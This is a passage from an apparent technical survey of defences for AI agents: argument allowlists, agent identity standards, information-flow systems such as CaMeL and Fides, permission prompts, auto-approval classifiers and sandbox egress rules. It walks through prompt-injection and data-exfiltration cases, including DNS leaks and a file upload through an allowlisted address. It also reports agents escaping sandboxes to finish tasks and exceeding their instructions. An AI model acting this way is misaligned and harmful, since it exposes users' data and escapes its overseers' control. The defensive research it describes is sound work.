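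Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them limit which tools an agent can use, and they commonly check that arguments have the right format. By default, none checks whether the agent is allowed to use the specific values in each call. An attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's, so it passes the format check. Developers can add their own checks, and the study did not cover anything Stripe may do on its own servers.

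Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it against a simulated payment service. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a small program that compares a call's arguments with a list of permitted values. ScopeGate blocked the call because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also limits amounts and refuses any call that its policy does not cover.

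The list of permitted accounts must come from a source the model can't influence. If the agent could add accounts after reading an email, an attacker would only need to persuade it to add one before requesting the payment.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of evasion attempts. In a separate test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal before trying again. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized calls the model produced. The tests also exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Simply checking whether an amount exceeds the limit does not catch this value. In the main comparison, ScopeGate allowed all ten ordinary requests used to test for false refusals, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block real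 work.

Allowlists work well for values that an administrator can list in advance, such as account numbers, but not for the body of an email, because no list of acceptable messages could be complete. A misled agent could still send confidential figures to a colleague on the approved list, since both the tool and the recipient are permitted.

A stricter option is to have the user approve the exact request, including every argument, and refuse anything different. In tests by Tong and colleagues, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks submitted by a completely compromised agent and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. But under its strictest setting, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed was 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points lower. Users often delegate a task because they don't yet know all its details, and they can't approve an exact recipient or amount that the agent still has to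 find.

### Standards in 2026

Services do not yet share a format for describing an agent's identity and permissions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for one. Almost anyone can submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, and its publication does not mean the IETF endorses it.

Prakash reviewed a group of drafts from early 2026 and found that they addressed different parts of the problem. One, AIMS, describes how existing identity systems could work together, but its authorization section still read "TODO Security". Another, WIMSE, links an agent's identity to its owner's but does not cover chains of agents. Agentic JWT adds information about agents to a common token format, but holders cannot narrow a token's permissions themselves. A fourth draft covers creating and removing agents' accounts,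 not authorizing what they do. Prakash was promoting a competing protocol, which gave him a reason to emphasise what the others lacked.

Some proposals extend OAuth, which many companies already use. The draft Agent Authorization Profile adds fields for the agent's task, its permissions and the chain of delegation. The profile would be easier to adopt than a new system, but every delegation would still need a new token.

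The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comments until 2 April on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The topics included ways to prevent prompt injection and limit its effects. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for 10 November on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

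## Checking where data came from and asking the user

An access token limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't record why the agent chose an action. Other defences therefore track data through the agent, as AgentCap does for tool-call arguments. They intervene when untrusted text is about to influence a risky action or when private data is about to leave the agent.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

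In source-sink analysis, an engineer looks for paths from the ways an attacker can get in (sources) to the actions that could do harm (sinks). OpenAI counts both sending a message and following a link as possible sinks. Harm requires a complete path, so a defender can prevent it by breaking the path at any point.

The same reasoning applies to data theft through the "lethal trifecta" behind EchoLeak (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out). Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that GitHub's MCP server provided all three by itself. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the way data gets out, but nobody does this for users who combine tools from different makers. Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three.

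Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include any change of state, such as deleting a file or making a payment. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. Meta's example is an email assistant that would normally have all three.

| Property restricted | How the assistant would work | What the user gives up |
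|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment without real data | Help with their own mailbox |
| External actions | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

Each restriction removes something people want from an email assistant. The same is true of a travel assistant, because it searches the web, holds the user's details and makes bookings. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive.

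Both rules are also coarse. They treat everything an agent does in a session after reading a stranger's email as suspect, even actions the email did not affect. A more precise rule needs a record of which text influenced which action, and popular agents do not keep their inputs separate enough to provide one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

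### How CaMeL follows each value

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model chooses the actions and another, without tools, reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes how the two models work with an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan:

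1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model does not see the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which can only return a value.
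4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted uses. A value derived from others takes on their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels on the call's arguments.

If the policy objects, CaMeL can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email a draft budget to Maria, whose address is in shared meeting notes. The planning model writes a program that reads the notes, uses the second model to find Maria's address in them, opens the budget and emails it to that address. An attacker who can edit the notes has added a line that gives a false new address for Maria.

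| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The user's files | Yes | The user and Maria |
| Recipient's address | The shared notes, through the second model | No | Anyone who can open the notes |

The second model accepts the false line and returns the attacker's address. The attacker cannot add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes. But the false address would redirect an existing step, so the policy has to block that step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a suitable policy, which forbids sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. The attacker is not authorised to read the budget, so the interpreter stops the email.

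If the notes contained Maria's real address, the policy would allow the same call. But if the user had not yet given Maria access to the budget, the policy would block the legitimate email too, and people often email a file because the recipient doesn't have it.

### What the AgentDojo tests found

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded from the attacks it was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

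Garby and colleagues found a much higher cost when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with newer models. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which uses the same separation. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
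| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The completion rates are uncertain by about 20 points or more in either direction, and the attack counts for CaMeL leave out runs that did not finish. But the policy checks similarly reduced completion with a second model, MiMo-v2.5, from 70.8% to 37.5%.

Separating the two models stopped nearly every attack even without the policies. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. In the rest, the plan already contained the steps an attacker would need, but AgentDojo's attacks rarely exploited this, probably because they were written to redirect ordinary agents rather than to plant a false value in a fixed plan. The small number of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often the policies would matter against an attacker who knew the design.

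In the one successful attack on CaMeL with GPT-5.2, the planning model undid the separation. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For example, if a program changes a public variable only when the user's balance is low, anyone who sees the variable unchanged learns that the balance is high. CaMeL still labels the variable as public because no assignment took place. A computer-checked proof rules out such mistakes in Randori's interpreter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that refusals can leak information too. An attacker who sees the arguments of requests blocked by a CaMeL-style system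 can learn about private data, but seeing only the refused tool's name is harmless.

### Fides and later designs

CaMeL's planning model fixes its program at the start. Fides, a system from Microsoft, plans one step at a time, so it can adjust its plan based on earlier results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fides keeps untrusted text away from the planner while it works this way.

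When a tool returns an email, Fides may show the planner the trusted fields but replace the untrusted body with a variable name. The planner can pass that variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a second model summarise them into a new variable. For a messaging tool, the policy can require that the recipient be chosen in a trusted context but allow the message to contain untrusted text.

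Costa and colleagues tested agents using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on Fides without policy checks and none on Fides with them. They had labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks. A company deploying Fides would have to decide what to trust without knowing which fields attackers would use. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

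| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent made it far less useful in three of the four settings, because one untrusted email in the context blocked many later actions. Fides recovered part of that loss by keeping the email out of the context. It did worse on travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised Fides's travel score to 68%. Better models can therefore restore some of the lost usefulness, but they can't help with tasks the policies forbid.

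*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to check a whole piece of model-written code, including where its data may go, before any of it runs. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

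The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's fixed attacks seldom exploited the gap between agents, although the Slack example shows that an attacker could.

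### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

An agent cannot plan some requests without reading untrusted text. If a user asks it to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the right tool calls depend on what the app contains. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks in this category, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

Fides partly solves this problem by restricting the answers a second model can give the planner. Suppose a user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The second model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the planner sees a yes, it has the second model pass the details to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false appointment, but couldn't fit an instruction to send money into a yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their benchmark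 tests, so those results don't show how well the method works.

Randori instead lets the planning model approve some uses of untrusted data before the agent has read any of it. Without this option, Qwen3.7-plus's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. But the option also allowed both successful attacks on Randori. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request.

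The agent did what the user asked in both runs, and a record of where the data came from could not have shown that the payment request was false. A changed account number in a supplier's invoice poses the same problem, because a policy that refuses every such number also blocks legitimate bills. Comparing the number with accounts the user has paid before would help, but only for existing suppliers.

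A false statement can also spoil a result without affecting any tool call. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the second model to produce an empty summary. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, so a policy that checks only the recipient would allow it. A policy could also require the message to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of untrusted mail.

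Writing good policies is also slow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that they require manual expertise and that there is no method for deriving them automatically, which becomes a bottleneck when an agent operates in a large, changing environment.

### Safe Url

A developer can protect one kind of sink without labelling every value. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It checks web addresses, which the EchoLeak attack used to send out stolen data.

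OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of reputable websites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on one controlled by an attacker. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which could train people to click through them.

Safe Url therefore checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web addresses, which OpenAI builds with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it is, somebody published the address independently of this conversation and it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. An address that combines an attacker's site with the user's private data would normally not be in the index. If an address is missing, the software tells the agent to try another way or shows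 the user a warning.

The warning displays the address and a notice that it may include information from the conversation. Sharing that information is sometimes useful. In OpenAI's example, a link to a car-search service reveals that the user lives in London. The user may be happy to share this to get local results, and the software cannot decide that for them. ChatGPT also asks the user to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

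The check covers only data in the URL. It does not show whether the page is trustworthy, so it would not have stopped an agent from recommending the fake DeBank site.

### What a confirmation prompt needs to show

CaMeL, Safe Url and the Rule of Two can all fall back on asking the user. This helps only if the approval request shows what is wrong. In the WhatsApp demonstration, Cursor asked for approval of a message that appeared to say "Hi", while the stolen chats were out of view.

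The confirmation prompt for the budget email should show the full address and the attached file, and warn that the address came from shared notes and has no access to the budget. CaMeL's labels contain the information needed for that warning. A generic "Allow the agent to send an email?" would give the user almost no basis for deciding. The software should build the prompt from the tool call itself, because a misled agent could describe the email in reassuring terms.

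How carefully users review a request may also depend on the size of the decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A plan shows users more of what the agent intends to do. However, they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger.

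### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the feature's original design, reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The August 2026 report gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and these rates alone cannot show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

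In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

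The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may understate how often people catch such commands. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative. But the drop after repeated prompts is consistent with people approving by habit.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Adding more prompts may therefore lead users to turn them off entirely.

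### Automating routine approvals

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which software approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the current project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A language-model classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

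The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations. This prevents a planted email from reaching the classifier directly and keeps a misled agent's justifications from influencing it. However, removing this text also hides where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job's name from a database or made it up.

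The original classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

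In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the company's experiment, far more than the testers did. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, no injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so this test could not show much benefit from the classifier. OpenAI's comparable review mode reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

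Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Automating routine approvals should leave users less tired when they review these changes, but fewer prompts will not be enough, because the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

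## Running agents in a sandbox

Users and classifiers both approve some harmful commands. A sandbox limits what a command can do once it is running. The operating system, or a virtual machine around the agent, checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a server, regardless of why the model ran the command.

### What a sandbox enforces

A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request called a system call. A sandbox adds rules at this point, so a forbidden request returns an error. The rules usually cover:

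- **Files.** Commands may write in the project folder but not elsewhere, and they may be unable to read some folders.
- **Processes.** Every program that a command starts inherits the same limits, so a script cannot escape them by launching another script.
- **Credentials.** The sandbox can hide files and settings that contain passwords and access keys.
- **Egress.** Commands can connect only to approved addresses, or to none.

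These checks need to run somewhere the agent cannot alter. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took control of that code could bypass the checks.

Protection also has to start before any untrusted code can run. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company learned of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before Claude Code had asked for any consent. In one case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file when the user opened the folder, before asking whether they trusted it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing such settings.

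### One harmful command

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email asking them to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

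Suppose Claude tries to carry out all three steps with one shell command inside a sandbox. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Step | Claude Code's default sandbox rules | The same sandbox with the credentials file blocked | A virtual machine that contains only the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the credentials | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, because the file is not there |
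| Encode them | Succeeds | Nothing to encode | Nothing to encode |
| Send them to the attacker | Waits for approval | Nothing to send | Nothing to send |

According to Anthropic's documentation, the default rules let commands read almost the whole computer, including credential files, so the default protection against this command is the network rule. The list of approved domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user before connecting to a new one. An employee who had just pasted in the prompt might well approve the connection. An administrator can set the sandbox to refuse every unlisted domain without asking the user.

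Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tool for reading files runs outside it and follows separate permission rules. So blocking a credentials file in the sandbox does not stop that tool from reading it. MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar environment to put everything behind one boundary.

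### Protecting the host and the network

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes two boundaries around a sandboxed agent. The first separates the agent from the host, the computer it runs on, and protects the host's programs and any files the user has not shared. The second separates the agent from the network, which protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from an agent that has turned hostile.

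A weakness in either the file restrictions or the network restrictions can undermine the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it could add a command to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and the command would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to such startup files and to Claude Code's own settings, even inside the project folder.

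A sandbox still leaves the user's project exposed, because the agent needs access to it. Prasakis's SideKernel, a sandbox for Mac users, runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine and shares the current folder with it. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can instead share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletion. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends that Codex users save their work in version control often, which makes damage easier to undo.

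### Types of isolation

The main types of sandbox differ in where they separate the agent's code from the host.

Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux add access rules to the host's kernel. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Containers work in a similar way but package a program with the files it needs. All of these share the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha (2026) warns in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel flaw can therefore be enough for code to escape a container.

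WebAssembly puts the boundary inside a language runtime, a program that executes code written or compiled for it. It offers near-native speed and strict memory safety, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). But a coding agent needs a shell, compilers and package managers, which mostly exist as ordinary programs not compiled for WebAssembly. Capsule, a WebAssembly sandbox in Prasakis's comparison, has no interactive shell.

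gVisor places a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles system calls itself, which leaves less of the host's kernel open to attack. A microVM, such as one run by Firecracker, goes further by giving the code its own kernel on virtual hardware. To reach the host, an attacker would have to break out through the program that manages the virtual machine.

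*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares startup times for several of these approaches. Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, also called Sandlock, combines Landlock with a system-call filter.

| Isolation | Startup time | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the shared kernel | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Some tools stop working | A kernel flaw or an overly broad rule |
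| Container | About 300 ms for Docker without administrator rights | Someone has to build and maintain its files | A kernel flaw |
| WebAssembly | Not compared | Programs need a WebAssembly version | A flaw in the runtime or the functions it offers |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | Slower system calls, and some incompatible tools | A flaw in gVisor or the host kernel functions it uses |
| Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms | Requires hardware virtualization | A flaw in the virtual machine software |

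Startup time matters most when an agent opens a new sandbox for every command. Over a hundred commands, startup would add about 30 seconds with Docker but less than a second with Sandlock. If one sandbox lasts for the whole session, the difference hardly matters.

Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers but does not rank them against Seatbelt, because the ranking depends on the expected attack. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, the Linux system-call filter and virtual machines have all been dependable, but a network proxy it built itself failed. A user worried about stolen data should probably put more effort into network rules than into choosing between a container and a microVM.

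Strong isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for it. Companies often run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but it cannot monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

### Egress allowlists

An egress allowlist lists the addresses that sandboxed programs may contact. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command can connect to the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved traffic. Programs that cannot use the proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect even to an approved address.

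By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the name of the site that a program requests but does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could name an approved site and use the connection to reach a different one. Approving a broad service such as GitHub creates a simpler problem, because an attacker can have an account there too.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes one that checks the path and type of each request as well as the site. Such a proxy could allow downloads from a site but block uploads. Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's own certificate for this to work, and the proxy can then read everything they send.

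Even a service that only supplies software can give an agent more than its task requires. In one set of coding tasks, the public Go package server also offered later versions of the project the agent had to fix, so the agent could have downloaded the answer. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) warns that the same service can carry data out of a sandbox, because it fetches content from elsewhere on request.

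Looking up a site's address can also leak data. These lookups use the Domain Name System (DNS), which a filter that covers only web connections does not block. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's own sandbox, closes this route by giving the virtual machine no network card and looking up addresses on the host.

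### Proxies that hold credentials

An agent often needs an access key to use a service, but the key itself can stay outside the sandbox. Tracekit Box handles a request in four steps:

1. The sandbox contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the key.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request that includes the placeholder.
3. The proxy checks that the request is going to a service approved for that key, then replaces the placeholder with the real key.
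4. If the service repeats the key in its reply, the proxy removes it before passing the reply to the sandbox.

An attacker who fully controls the agent can steal only the placeholder. Claude Code offers a similar option, though users have to configure it and let the proxy decrypt traffic. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

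*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that adopted a credential proxy because an audit had found 12 access keys in a startup file that agents could read. The new design keeps all keys out of the agents' containers and gives each type of agent its own list of approved addresses. A proxy that serves several agents also has to tell them apart. In *Aegis OS* (2026), each sandbox has a random token that it must present on every connection, so one agent cannot use another's identity.

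A misled agent can still use the key through the proxy. Claude Code's web version reduces this risk for Git by checking that the agent is sending code to the right branch before adding the user's credentials. An attacker could still persuade the agent to send harmful code to that branch. A capability-scoped token would add a further limit at the service itself.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

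Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June describe different starting points for agents on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The same |
| Network access | No approved domains; normally asks about each new one | Off; asks before running a command that needs it |
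| Command that fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside, usually after approval | Codex asks before running it outside |
| Windows | Works only inside a Linux environment (WSL2) | Has its own Windows sandbox |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox after a user has turned it on. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. A company can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, and can also forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox. Unless the company forbids retries, a user's earlier approval of a type of command automatically covers running it outside the sandbox.

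Codex makes some files in the project folder read-only, including its own settings and the project's version history. Its web search normally uses stored copies of pages rather than live ones, which reduces exposure to newly planted instructions. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July, that lets users block access to particular files in an otherwise accessible folder, such as files that usually hold passwords.

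Codex users can also turn these limits off with a mode OpenAI calls "danger-full-access", which removes both the file and network boundaries. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Data that leaves through a permitted service

A sandbox applies the same rules to a command regardless of its purpose, so an attacker may be able to use any connection the agent needs for legitimate work.

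In a case Anthropic published in May 2026, an outside researcher stole files from Claude Cowork without breaking its virtual machine. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the company had put their address on the allowlist. A file the researcher placed in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

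Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function there. It fixed this leak with a second proxy that accepts only the credential Cowork received for the current session. SideKernel has a switch that blocks all network traffic except connections to the same Anthropic address, so even an allowlist with one entry can still leave open the route this attack used.

Email is harder to restrict. An assistant with permission to send email can send a contract to the wrong person, even if all its commands run in a microVM. In many products, the request to send the email does not pass through the sandbox, because the email tool is an MCP server that runs elsewhere. Cowork's local MCP servers, for example, originally ran inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there and some needed access to other programs on the computer.

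Dividing a task between sandboxes can reduce this problem. Wang and Zheng describe a sequence in which one stage can read private data but has no network access, and another can use the network but never receives that data. The kernel enforces the separation, so it holds even if the model follows planted instructions. This design does not help when the user wants the private data sent somewhere, because some stage then needs both the data and network access.

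### Failures of containment in 2026

Sandboxes can also fail because of flaws or setup mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation environment through a chain of vulnerabilities and reached outside systems, as Prasakis recounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that a misconfiguration had connected the company's test models to the internet. Agents can escape even when nobody is attacking them, and Anthropic has seen Claude models do so to finish a task.

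Administrators can catch some configuration mistakes by testing the restrictions before an agent starts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues did this in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents. Before each run, a program tried to break every rule, and the run went ahead only if every attempt failed. Such a test would probably detect an accidental internet connection, but could not detect a flaw nobody had thought to test for.

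### What restrictions cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much a strict sandbox reduces an agent's usefulness. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent full administrator rights and open network access. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third also limited network access to an allowlist and made most of the file system read-only.

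Under the strictest policy, every agent's task completion rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in completion rate but the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, but its completion rate fell by 18 points. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

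Seven tasks, 7.9% of the total, required something that the policy prohibited, so no agent could have completed them. They could account for up to 7.9 percentage points of each agent's loss. Strict marking of a few correct solutions also slightly exaggerated the losses.

GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost administrator rights, then only to 53.9% with network and file limits as well. Terminal-Bench normally gives agents free control of their environment, so the drop may be smaller in everyday programming, where many tasks need no administrator rights.

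The agents also had no warning of the restrictions and had to infer them from error messages. Clearer refusals might help. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error that gives the reason, so programs do not wait for a connection that will never open. Claude Code tells the agent which address the sandbox blocked.

### Who uses sandboxes

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

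Prasakis describes the survey as informal and expects actual use to be much lower, because a third of the coding-agent users worked in security. But some respondents may have used a sandbox without counting it. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used one also said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to 48.5%.

The 33 current and former users reported mostly practical problems. Eight had trouble with network connections, and eight had to set up their tools and logins again inside the sandbox. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. SideKernel addresses these complaints by copying the user's Claude Code setup into the virtual machine, sharing the current folder automatically and making programs in the sandbox reachable from the host. The last feature adds risk, since a malicious agent could use it to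 offer a harmful service to the host.

A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, because commands could run inside the sandbox without separate approval. Users then have fewer prompts to approve out of habit. However, 21 of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it, so turning the sandbox on by default, as Codex does, would probably protect more of them than making setup easier.

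## One attack followed through all the defences

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company installs a skill for handling invoices. It contains only written instructions, with no scripts. When an invoice arrives by email, the instructions tell the agent to read it, look up the supplier in the accounting software, draft a payment and email the supplier an acknowledgement. They also tell the agent to submit the company's and the supplier's account details for validation to a "compliance service", which belongs to the attacker who wrote the skill.

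In this invented case, the company uses seven defences. We let the attack continue past each one to show what the next would do.

### The malicious skill

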